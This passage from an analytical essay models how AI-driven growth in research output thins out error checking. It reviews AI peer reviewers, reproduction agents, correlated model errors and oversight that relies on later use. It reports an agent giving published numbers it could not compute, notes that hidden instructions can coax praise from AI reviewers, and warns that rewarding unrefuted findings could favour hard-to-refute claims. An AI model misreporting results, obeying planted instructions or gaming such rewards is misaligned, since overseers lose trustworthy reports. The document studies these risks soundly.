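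The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and any code the authors had submitted. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and the worst human reviewer.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well-supported criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
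| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. This may be partly because they were limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and included more small points. But when Kim and colleagues later allowed a newer model up to fifteen criticisms, an automated judge rated the quality just as high. All three models in the table are about a year old.

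AI reviewers repeat each other much more than people do. When the researchers paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as another human did. All three AI reviewers together raised only 46%, so replacing the human reviewers with them would have lost more than half of the human criticisms.

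Of the AI reviewers' points, 26% were ones no human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. Many of these points came from tedious work. In one physics paper, an AI reviewer compared the equations with the submitted code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who rated that criticism was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

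The AI reviewers' most common weakness was not knowing what is normal in a field. One criticized a particle-physics paper for lacking the details needed to reproduce its analysis, but CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps those details internal. Another criticized an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to correcting it.

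The study measures the quality of the criticisms. It can't show what share of the central errors the reviewers found, because nobody knows how many the 82 papers contained.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in which each of the 22,977 papers in full review for the 2026 conference received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews were labelled, unlike the undisclosed ones at ICLR. They did not include scores or replace any human reviewers.

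The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, at under $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing, which would have cost less than $23,000. If a human review takes two hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume for NeurIPS, one more human review per paper would have taken about 46,000 hours.

Authors, reviewers and organisers returned 5,834 survey responses. They rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, by the widest margin for spotting technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and focused more on minor points. 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

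Among reviewers and organisers, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The reviews were cheap, but an error found by an AI review stays in the paper unless somebody acts on it.

To measure detection, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, one at a time. The full system found 64% of them, while the same model with a single instruction found 43%. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found 29% of major errors, but that result isn't directly comparable because some of the AAAI errors concerned presentation or a paper's stated importance, and each was a local change to the text.

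Detection rates also depend heavily on the system. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 recent preprints and tested twelve reviewing systems on them. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The best system on astrophysics, built by the team, found 71%, and the best on machine learning found 81%. Two small models trained specifically to review papers or find errors caught less than 3% in either field. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that two older models caught 12% of planted errors, or 22% when told to verify the paper's claims.

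So readers can't tell much about how well a paper was checked just from knowing that it had an AI review. A journal that wants to count AI reviews as checks should report which system it used, how often that system misses problems, and how often it raises false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues put the false alarm rate below 10% for most systems.

### Rerunning published analyses

AI agents can now read a paper and often rerun its analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports an especially informative test, because the researchers knew the right answers. They took 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, ran each paper's code three times, and kept only results that came out the same each time. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing.

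Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, then had to reproduce the results from the data and code, without seeing the paper.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the right answer, out of 221 | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task right, out of 54 | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Impossible tasks that the agent recognised | 100% | 100% |
| The same, when the agent could also read the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

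The second row gives a false-alarm rate. If an editor treated every failure as a sign of trouble, Claude Code would have raised a false alarm on 22% of the papers and Codex on 64%. Even the lower rate is a problem when real errors are rare. Suppose an agent reruns 1,000 papers, of which 50 contain an error that a rerun would expose. If it flags all 50 along with 22% of the others, the editor gets 259 alarms, and about four out of five are false.

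The last row shows the opposite mistake. When Claude Code could read the paper, it sometimes gave the published number for a result it had no way of calculating. So an editor who wants an independent check should withhold the paper from the agent, even though access to it slightly improved performance on the other tasks.

Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test whether the agents notice when a published result is wrong. If a paper misreports a number, an agent that reruns the code correctly should get a different one, but nobody measured how often this exposes the error. Newer models have since replaced the ones both agents used, so the agents' error rates may already be out of date.

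Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used an AI workflow to rerun 92 political-science studies and succeeded with 87%. Every failure came from incomplete data or code. Xu and Yang had fixed the workflow each time a new kind of problem came up, so it might do worse on other studies.

*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) is the largest effort, covering 4,452 articles from the five leading economics journals. By comparison, SCORE tested reproducibility for 143 papers. Schwartz and colleagues report discrepancies between the published and recalculated results in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). A discrepancy can be anything from a rounding difference in an appendix to a mistake that reverses the conclusion, so 78% isn't an error rate. The researchers also tested how fragile the results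 were in 1,908 articles. In half of these, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

An agent can also write its own analysis instead of running the authors' code. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) had a model do this for 180 studies from SCORE. The model produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. Among those, it reached the original conclusion in 80% and closely matched the effect size in 24%. In a subset that people had also reanalysed, the model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of studies, while the people agreed in 83%.

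The model's 95% agreement with the original conclusions doesn't show that it was more accurate than the human analysts. It had read the papers and was told to test the authors' claim, while the analysts were free to choose a different approach. Its estimates had almost no correlation with theirs. If some of the original conclusions were wrong, an analyst who agreed with them less often could have been the better check.

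Agents also fail to replicate some sound papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that an agent called Faraday failed to replicate several results that the researchers had good reason to trust.

### Shared blind spots

If one AI check misses too many errors, an editor can pay for another. Suppose each check finds 60% of errors. If the two checks miss errors independently, together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and find 84%. If they both miss the same errors, the detection rate stays at 60%.

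AI systems fall somewhere between these cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine AI models made the same mistakes on 1,000 test questions. Independent models would almost never all be wrong at once, but these were on 5.1% of the questions. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\rho$, was 0.39. The number of independent judges to which $n$ correlated ones are equivalent is

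$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which is about 2.2 for these nine. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, so even a thousand such models would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

Using models from different companies provides fewer independent checks than the number of models suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family didn't eliminate the shared errors. The study wasn't about reviewing papers, where the models' errors could be more or less correlated.

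With a correlation of 0.39, two AI passes that each find 60% of errors would together find about 75%, well short of the 84% expected if their misses were independent. Adding a human reviewer to one AI pass would bring the total to 72%, if the reviewer found 29% of errors, as in the *BMJ* trial, and missed errors independently of the AI. A second AI pass is therefore still a good use of another dollar despite shared blind spots, though a third or fourth would add less and less.

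An AI checker's blind spots matter more when an AI system also wrote or corrected the paper. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and the author uses a model to find and fix 60 of them. A journal's AI reviewer with different blind spots could find 24 of the remaining 40, but one with the same blind spots would find none. Its clean report would only show that the author had used a similar model. The journal would do better with a different kind of check, such as a review by a human specialist or a rerun of the code.

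Authors can also mislead an AI reviewer on purpose. Ananya (2026) covers the problem in the *Science News* article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. A dishonest author could use ICML's technique of hiding instructions to ask for praise. Even without such tricks, AI reviewers can give too much weight to a paper's appearance. When Alharbi gave the two older models a paper's figures as well as its text, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores.

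### What the files leave out

An AI reviewer can judge a study only from the files its authors provide, and those files can leave out a lot. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on independent teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, because they then had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude.

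An agent that starts from the final dataset skips the steps that produced it. It would have repeated the error in the Potsdam climate paper, unless it also looked for unusual values or tested how much the result depended on each country.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed AI systems that carry out research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and logs needed to confirm that the code produced the reported numbers. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, automated verifiers caught nearly all planted failures in running code when they had the logs, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, which showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems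 in 114 AI Research Papers*.

Neither human nor AI reviewers visit the laboratory, so they can't tell from a manuscript that somebody mislabelled a sample. Finding out usually takes a new experiment. AI has made reading and recalculating much less work, but replicating a clinical study still takes time and new patients.

### Sorting the alarms

People also have to decide which AI criticisms are worth acting on. For the *Economist* article that Cowen quotes, Refine, a company that checks research, ran several AI models on 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026, and a person reviewed the results for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only about one paper in ten had a grave error.

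The 45 scientists in the *Nature* study took roughly seven to ten minutes per rating. At that pace, judging all 4,158 issues would take 500 to 660 hours, or five to seven hours per paper. An ordinary review takes about six hours, so judging every AI criticism of a paper could take experts as long as reviewing it from scratch.

The systems are still weak at putting serious errors first, which would save people from having to read every criticism. Respondents at AAAI and the scientists in the *Nature* study complained that AI reviewers overemphasized small points. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) finds that the newest models often take their criticisms from deep in a paper's appendix and rarely engage with its main idea. Some of those criticisms may still matter, since machine-learning authors often put their proofs there. An editor also can't rely on keeping only the criticisms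 in which the model is most confident. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that their verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding when a paper doesn't need a human reader.

Authors can sort these alarms fastest because they know the paper. They can often dismiss a mistaken criticism in a minute and recognize a serious one at once. An AI check before posting, as Gehrunger recommends, is therefore probably the use of these systems that takes the least human time. But it works only for authors who want to find their errors. A paper mill could use the same report to hide the signs that would have exposed its papers.

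## What the cases share, and how output growth changes the share of findings checked

Papers multiplied in almost every case so far, and the people who check them rarely multiplied as fast.

| Case | What grew | Who checks | Did the checkers grow too? | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals on ScholarOne, 2018–2025 | Submissions, by roughly 75% | Invited reviewers | Partly: agreed reviews probably rose by about a quarter | Reviews per submission, as editors rejected more at the desk |
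| Readers, 1977–2012 | Articles read per academic, by three-quarters | Academics, in passing | Barely: reading hours rose by an eighth | Minutes per article |
| *Organization Science* | Submissions, by 24% to 42% | Editors and reviewers | Yes: the journal nearly doubled its editors | Perhaps attention to data, in AI-written reviews |
| ICLR 2026 | Submissions, by 68% in a year | Mostly other authors | Partly: the reviewer list grew by 18% | Probably time per review |
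| arXiv, 2024–2026 | Monthly submissions, which doubled | Volunteer moderators, who screen but rarely check | No sign of it | Quick posting, then unlimited posting |
| OpenAI's mathematics release | 722 manuscripts in a day | Specialists, volunteers and Lean | Lean took on perhaps 250 to 280 main theorems | Checking before release |
| AI reviewers | AI criticisms, at very low cost | AI systems, with people sorting the alarms | The AI systems did, the people did not | Time to sort the alarms |

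Some people handled the growth by turning papers away, as editors do with desk rejections and arXiv does with its cap. Others spent less time on each paper, which is harder for outsiders to see.

The calculations below count checks and treat them all as equally thorough, so hastier reviewing would appear as a lower detection rate. Numbers that don't come from a named source or an earlier case are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

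### A fixed number of checks

The bleakest assumption is that output grows and the number of checks doesn't. Suppose researchers carry out $K$ checks on $N$ findings, and each check lands on a finding at random. A given finding escapes one check with probability $1 - 1/N$, and escapes all of them with probability $(1 - 1/N)^K$. When $N$ is large, this is very close to $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda = K/N$ is the average number of checks per finding. So

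$$\text{coverage} = 1 - e^{-\lambda}.$$

Tenfold output divides λ by ten. The last column shows what the same checks would cover if nobody checked a finding twice.

| Checks per finding before growth (λ) | Coverage before | Coverage after tenfold growth | After growth, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 26% | 30% |

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes a "verification multiplier": if researchers produce *k* times as many manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays fixed, the checking available for each one falls to roughly 1/*k*. The share of findings that get checked at all falls that steeply only when checks are already scarce. If there is an average of three checks per finding to begin with, many findings are checked more than once, so a tenfold increase in output reduces the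 share checked to about a quarter of its old level instead of a tenth.

Peer review is close to the bottom row, since most published papers get two or three reviews, though each reviewer misses most of the major errors. Replication covers a far smaller share of papers than the top row. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a count in which 1% of studies in 100 high-impact journals were replications, and *Rate and success of study replication in ecology and evolution* found nine replications among 38,730 papers, or 0.023%. Starting from 1%, a tenfold increase in output with no extra replications would cut the share to 0.1%.

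Checks are also wasted when later readers can't find the results and have to repeat the work. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one researcher checks a paper's key lemma, another runs its code and a reading group finds an unfair comparison, but the results stay in private notes, referee reports and social media posts. A public record of checks would help most when there is about one check per finding. Avoiding repeats could then raise the share of findings checked from 63% to as much as 100%. At 0.1 checks per finding, it could raise the share only from 9.5% to 10%, because there are few repeats to avoid.

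The supply of journal reviews has grown, contrary to the fixed-checks assumption. On the most likely estimate for ScholarOne, submissions rose by 75% and agreed reviews by 28%. If reviews kept responding to growth in the same way, they would rise 2.8-fold while output rose tenfold. Coverage that started at 95% would fall to 56%, compared with 26% if the number of reviews stayed fixed. This extrapolates a long way from seven years of data, but it suggests that assuming a fixed supply is too pessimistic for peer review.

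### What a clean result is worth

When a smaller share of claims is checked, finding no errors is also weaker evidence that the work is sound. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates this effect for a document with many claims, of which a reader can check only a few. Suppose half of all such documents are sound, the other half contain two false claims each, and the reader checks five claims at random. The table gives the chance that a document is sound if all five pass.

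| Claims in the document | Share the reader checks | Chance that the document is sound | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 82% | 7 |
| 80 | 6.25% | 53% | 53 |

After the five checks, the reader of the longer document is hardly better informed than at the start, when the chance was 50%. Bańka and Chudziak got almost the same results with documents they assembled from claims in two fact-checking datasets. They assumed that the reader always recognises a false claim, so readers would learn less from real checks.

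Length did much less harm when the number of false claims grew with the document. If a fifth of the claims in an unsound document are false, five checks will usually include at least one false claim, however long the document is. In that case, the chance that a passing document was sound fell only from 82% to 76% as length increased.

Likewise, a random sample of about 160 papers estimates the share of a field's papers that replicate with nearly the same margin of error whether the field has 4,000 papers or 40,000. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 55% for this share, based on 164 papers that SCORE did not choose purely at random. If output grew tenfold, such an estimate would not be much harder to produce, but it would be harder to find out which particular findings are false, because each one has to be checked.

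### Checks that arrive with new papers

Publishing more papers can also lead to more checks. A researcher who builds on an earlier finding sometimes repeats it first, and a conference that requires authors to review gets new reviewers along with new submissions. Suppose each new paper includes tests of $c$ earlier findings on average. Ten times as many papers then include ten times as many tests, so λ stays at $c$ however large the literature becomes.

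Something like this seems to have happened in research on brain injuries. *Establishing ground truth in the traumatic brain injury literature* searched 57,210 papers for words related to replication. Between 1984 and 2020, the number of papers with such words grew, but their share of the literature stayed roughly flat. The search matched 550 papers, and only 125 of those (0.2% of the literature) fell into either of the study's two categories of replication work.

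Whether λ stays the same depends on whether AI-written papers test the work they cite. Suppose 1,000 papers a year test 100 earlier findings between them, and AI adds another 9,000 papers.

| How often AI-written papers test earlier findings | Tests per paper overall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| As often as other papers | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Half as often | 0.055 | 5.4% |
| Never | 0.01 | 1.0% |

If AI-written papers never test anything, the result is the same as with a fixed number of checks.

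So far, only a minority of papers acknowledge that AI did much of the research. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that 6% of mathematics preprints in August credited AI with a substantial research contribution. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a figure of 14% for substantive use in the first 20 days of August, up from about 1% in March. If the papers in that 14% tested nothing, the average number of tests per paper would fall by only 14%. But the share is rising quickly, and some authors presumably don't disclose their use of AI.

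Nobody seems to have measured how often AI-written papers test what they cite, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites an examination of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions that found fabricated references in at least 50. The three to five reviewers assigned to each paper had not caught them. The submissions can't have tested those references, because the cited papers don't exist. If the examiners picked suspicious submissions, the share across the conference would be lower than one in six. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 41 million papers in which AI use was associated with higher output and more citations but less follow-on engagement. The study doesn't show that AI use caused these differences, and less engagement doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests.

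*Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems could make unchecked claims look checked. One system proposes a claim based on published positive results, another cites it as evidence, and the claim eventually appears to have been confirmed. Counting these confirmations would overestimate $c$, because no one had collected new data or repeated an analysis. The paper gives reasons to expect this but doesn't measure how often it happens.

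AI systems could also make testing more common. Agents can already rerun many published analyses, so a laboratory could require its research agents to rerun the code behind every result they rely on. Reviewing tools can at least compare a paper with its sources. Zubeldia and colleagues planted misrepresented citations in astrophysics papers, and their own system, which has to retrieve the cited papers, caught 47% of them, while no other system caught more than 27%. The advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already learned that literature. But retrieving a source only shows whether it supports the statement attributed to it, so someone still has to check whether the source is right.

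### Fast growth makes the literature young

Other researchers have had little time to check a finding published last month, and when output grows quickly, a large share of all findings are recent.

Suppose the number of new findings grows at a constant rate $g$, and each finding attracts checks at a yearly rate $h$, whatever its age. For every finding published today, there were $e^{-ga}$ published $a$ years ago, so findings of age $a$ make up a share $g e^{-ga}$ of the literature per year of age. A finding of that age has escaped every check with probability $e^{-ha}$. Adding up the unchecked findings of all ages gives

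$$\int_0^\infty g e^{-ga}\, e^{-ha}\, da = \frac{g}{g+h},$$

and the rest of the literature is checked, so

$$\text{coverage to date} = \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

These rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 34% means that output rises by 40% over a year. Submissions to arXiv grew that fast between September 2024 and September 2026. A rate of 13% corresponds to arXiv's growth in 2025.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Average age of a finding | Coverage if *h* is 2% | Coverage if *h* is 10% |
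|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 20 years | 29% | 67% |
| 13% | 5.3 years | 7.7 years | 13% | 43% |
| 34% | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.6% | 23% |

Half of all findings are always younger than the time output takes to double. If output doubles every two years, people have had less than two years to check half of the literature.

In every row, a ten-year-old finding has an 18% chance of having been checked if *h* is 2%. Coverage is lower in the bottom row because a much smaller share of its findings are that old. The fall in coverage is therefore harmful only if people rely on findings while they are new. Researchers tend to do this, since citations to a paper usually peak two to seven years after publication, when only 4% to 13% of findings would have been checked at this rate.

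The formula is more generous than it looks, because it keeps *h* fixed. For every finding to attract checks at the same rate in a growing literature, the total number of checks has to grow as fast as the literature does. How many checks each new paper must contribute follows from the formula. When output grows steadily, the findings published in a year equal $g$ times all the findings to date. If each new paper tests $c$ earlier findings, then $h = cg$, and

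$$\text{coverage to date} = \frac{cg}{g + cg} = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The growth rate has dropped out. Faster growth makes findings younger, but it also supplies more new papers to test each existing finding, and the two effects cancel. (With $c$ at 0.1, coverage is 9.1%, slightly below the 9.5% from the random-checks formula, because old findings collect repeat checks while new ones have none.)

Coverage falls from 29% to 5.6% because each new paper tests fewer earlier findings. Each tests 0.4 in the top row of the table and about 0.06 in the bottom row. If each paper kept testing 0.4, coverage would stay at 29%.

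Coverage also takes years to settle at its new level. Suppose growth jumped from 5% to 34% today.

| Years after the jump | Coverage if *h* stays at 2% | Coverage if the number of checks keeps growing at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% |
| 5 | 23% | 22% |
| 10 | 12% | 9% |
| 15 | 7% | 3% |

After two years, coverage has hardly moved in either column, even though output has doubled. Total coverage is therefore a poor early warning of a shortage of checks. The share checked among findings from the past two or three years would show the shortage much sooner.

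Checks before or soon after publication largely avoid the problem that recent findings have had little time to be checked. If a share $b$ of findings are checked before publication and the rest have to wait, coverage is $b + (1-b)\,h/(g+h)$. With $b$ at 10%, $h$ at 2% and growth at 34%, coverage is 15%, compared with 5.6% without the early checks. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* argues similarly for replicating findings soon after publication, since a failed replication can then reduce a finding's influence on later research. Lean proofs come earlier still. In OpenAI's release, roughly 35% to 39% of the manuscripts had a formal version of their main theorem by mid-November, and that share doesn't depend on how fast the mathematical literature is growing.

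### Aiming checks at the findings people use

Random checks are a useful baseline, but researchers usually choose what to check. Suppose a field has 1,000 findings, and 100 equally used findings account for 80% of all use. Researchers can do 50 checks, and they do them all on those 100. Output then grows tenfold, while the number of checks stays at 50.

| | Coverage | Use-weighted coverage | The same, with checks at random |
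|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth: 1,000 findings | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| After growth: 80% of use still on 100 findings | 0.5% | 40% | 0.5% |
| After growth: 80% of use spread over 1,000 findings | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5% |

The share of findings checked falls by 90% in both the middle and bottom rows. In the middle row, this makes no difference to most users, because hardly anyone relies on the additional findings. In the bottom row, use has spread out along with output, so a user is one-tenth as likely to be relying on a finding that someone has checked.

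The citation data suggest something in between, closer to the middle row. Chu and Evans found that the same number of top papers receives about a third smaller share of citations in a field that publishes ten times as many papers. If use followed the same pattern, use-weighted coverage would fall from 40% to about 27%. But citations are an incomplete record of use, and AI systems may spread their attention more widely than people do.

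Researchers also have to know which findings to check. If half of the 50 checks go to the 900 less-used findings instead of the 100 heavily used ones, use-weighted coverage before growth is about 21% instead of 40%, still about four times what random checks would achieve. Timing is a more serious difficulty, because use is easiest to predict once it has begun. For the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores didn't predict later citations. Waiting a few years makes it easier to choose the right findings, but people rely on unchecked ones in the meantime.

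Some results are important enough to attract checks. Axiom, for example, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which many other theorems depend on, and the classification held up. In October 2026 Axiom also published counterexamples to more than 30 claims in the literature about the classification, according to the cryptographer Bernstein's list of errors in published proofs. The same effort would probably have achieved far less on mathematics papers chosen at random.

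### An AI check for every paper

A check that misses an error doesn't help the people who use the finding. If each check has a detection rate $d$, and checks miss errors independently, the share of false findings that random checks expose is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda d}.$$

With 0.1 checks per finding and a detection rate of 0.5, this is 4.9%. After tenfold growth with no extra checks, it is 0.5%.

AI can supply the missing checks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI configurations on them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. At that price, a journal could check every paper even if output grew tenfold. The share of false findings exposed would then depend only on the detection rate.

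An AI reviewer can only detect errors that leave a trace in the files. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 findings are false, and a good enough reader could find 60 of these from the files. The other 40 have causes that leave no trace there, such as a mislabelled sample. An AI system checks every paper and catches 71% of those 60. Experts carry out 100 random checks, both before and after output grows, and detect either kind of error half the time.

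| Share of false findings exposed | 1,000 findings | 10,000 findings |
|---|---|---|
| By experts alone | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| By experts and AI | 45% | 43% |
| Among errors that the files don't reveal | 4.9% | 0.5% |

With the AI check, tenfold growth hardly changes the share of false findings that someone exposes, which is a strong argument against expecting scrutiny to collapse. But the AI check doesn't change the last row, because exposing those errors still takes an expert, a new experiment or a failed attempt to use the finding. The number of unexposed false findings also rises about tenfold, from 55 to 571.

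Litvak's results give a small example of what a check of the files can miss. Combining all the systems raised the total to 93 errors found, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the authors had reported all their measures. No system flagged that these were missing. A careful human reviewer could have asked for them, so omissions can in principle be detected.

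Adding more AI checks helps less than the formula implies, because the systems tend to miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Three AI systems checked an early draft over twelve rounds and found nothing wrong, but another AI checker, OSVerify, then found an error. If each round had an independent 30% chance of finding it, all twelve would have missed it only about one time in 70. OSVerify also found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, but none that made a main conclusion false.

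People also have to sort the comments. GPT-5.5 made about 51 per paper in Litvak's test. Sorting those would take six to nine hours at the pace of the scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues. All eleven configurations together made about 364 per paper, which would take 42 to 61 hours if nobody merged the duplicates. Litvak didn't test how many comments were correct, and some may have pointed to real flaws in the original papers.

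The maintainers of cURL, an open-source program for transferring data, have had this problem with reports of security flaws. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, about 20% of the reports they received in 2025 were AI-generated, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. At that rate, they had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw.

If editors and reviewers have to do the sorting, each paper again gets less of their time as output grows, because their total time is fixed. The time available for sorting grows with the number of papers if authors do it, except for papers that an AI system wrote and no person fully understands.

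### Which assumptions fit, and what matters most

At journals and at ICLR in 2026, reviewing capacity grew, but more slowly than submissions. ICLR's 2027 rules are meant to make reviewing increase along with submissions, but they still require fewer reviews than the papers need. *Organization Science* did keep the load on each reviewer level, but its submissions grew by at most 42%.

The effect of a young literature is largest on arXiv, where submissions recently doubled in two years and nobody has to check a paper before it appears. Citations support the assumption that people mostly use a small core of findings, but they give little evidence about which findings AI systems use. For mathematics, OpenAI's release supports two more optimistic assumptions: some checks come with the paper, and the most famous results are checked first. AI reviewers make it realistic to check every paper, but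 the share of errors they detect is well below 100%.

For errors that AI can't find in the files, the quantities combine simply. If a core of $m$ equally used findings accounts for a share $u$ of all use, and experts aim $k$ checks at different findings in that core, then

$$\text{chance that a check exposes a false core finding, weighted by use} = u \times \frac{k}{m} \times d.$$

If 100 findings account for 80% of use, 50 checks with a detection rate of 0.5 give a result of 20%. Doubling any of $u$, $k$ or $d$ would double the result, so the quantity that could change most matters most. The detection rate can at most double from 0.5, and the share of use can rise by only a quarter. On the middle estimate, agreed reviews on ScholarOne rose by 28% in seven years. But if output grows tenfold, the number of findings in the core could stay at 100, leaving the result at 20%, or rise to 1,000,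 cutting it to 2%.

The data are also weakest on the size of that core, since most of the evidence comes from citations by human authors. Companies that sell AI research assistants could help by publishing how often their systems rely on each paper. Researchers could then see whether use was spreading to more papers and which heavily used findings nobody had checked.

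## What this means for oversight that waits for later use to expose errors

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, and people can't always judge the results by reading them, because there may be too many or the reasoning may be too hard to follow. Developers can instead judge a system by whether its findings hold up when others use them. They can trust it with more important work if its findings hold up, and retrain or restrict it if its findings keep failing. They could also reward the system in training for findings that last.

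When later use exposes errors, people don't need to understand how the system reached a finding. A builder can trust a brand of cement after years of sound walls without knowing any chemistry. But bad cement cracks where the builder can see it, while many false findings are never used in a way that could expose them. The share that are used this way can fall steeply as output grows.

### How a false finding comes to light

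Later use exposes a false finding only if four things happen:

1. Somebody uses the finding.
2. The use is one that would fail if the finding were false.
3. People trace the failure back to the finding, instead of blaming the equipment or bad luck.
4. They do so in time, before serious harm and before developers have decided how far to trust the system.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 findings, of which 100 are false. People use 20% of the false ones, 30% of those uses fail, and people trace half of the failures back to their source. The number of exposed errors is then

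$$100 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 3.$$

These percentages are invented, and none of them looks alarming by itself, but together they leave 97 of the 100 false findings undiscovered. If one of the other three is discovered too late, only two of the discoveries help.

The chain works much better for findings that many people use. With the same percentages, a single use exposes a false finding 15% of the time, while twenty independent uses would expose it 96% of the time. But the uses have to be different enough to count as independent, and each has to be able to fail, which the central banks' use of the Potsdam climate projections could not.

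The fourth condition is easy to overlook because the method still appears to have worked when an error comes to light late. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the example of thalidomide, a sedative that chemists produced before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Use exposed the error, but only after the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

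### Why silence is weak evidence

If nobody has reported a problem with a finding, that is some evidence in its favour. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that somebody would have reported a problem if there were one. The table starts from a system whose findings are false 10% of the time.

| Chance that later use exposes a false finding | Chance that a finding is false if no problem has come to light |
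|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

With the 3% from the example, silence hardly changes anything.

Counting exposed errors is also a poor way to compare two systems. Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 findings, and one gets 5% of them wrong while the other gets 10% wrong. On average, use would expose 1.5 errors from the better system and three from the worse one. With numbers this small, the worse system would have no more exposed errors than the better one about a third of the time.

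A system can also have a clean record because of the kind of research it does. If it mostly produces forecasts for 2050, hardly any of its errors will come to light this decade. If developers reward a system for findings that nobody has refuted, training could favour claims that are hard to refute over claims that are true. Catalini and colleagues worry about a similar problem in fields with slow feedback, such as corporate strategy, where an AI agent can do well on short-term measures while the real failure takes years to appear.

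### Correcting errors and estimating an error rate

People might want later use to serve two purposes. One is to correct each false finding, which requires checking a large share of all findings. The other is to learn how often a system is wrong, so that they know how far to trust it. A random audit is enough for the second purpose, and its size depends very little on how much the system produces.

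To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, auditors need to check about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

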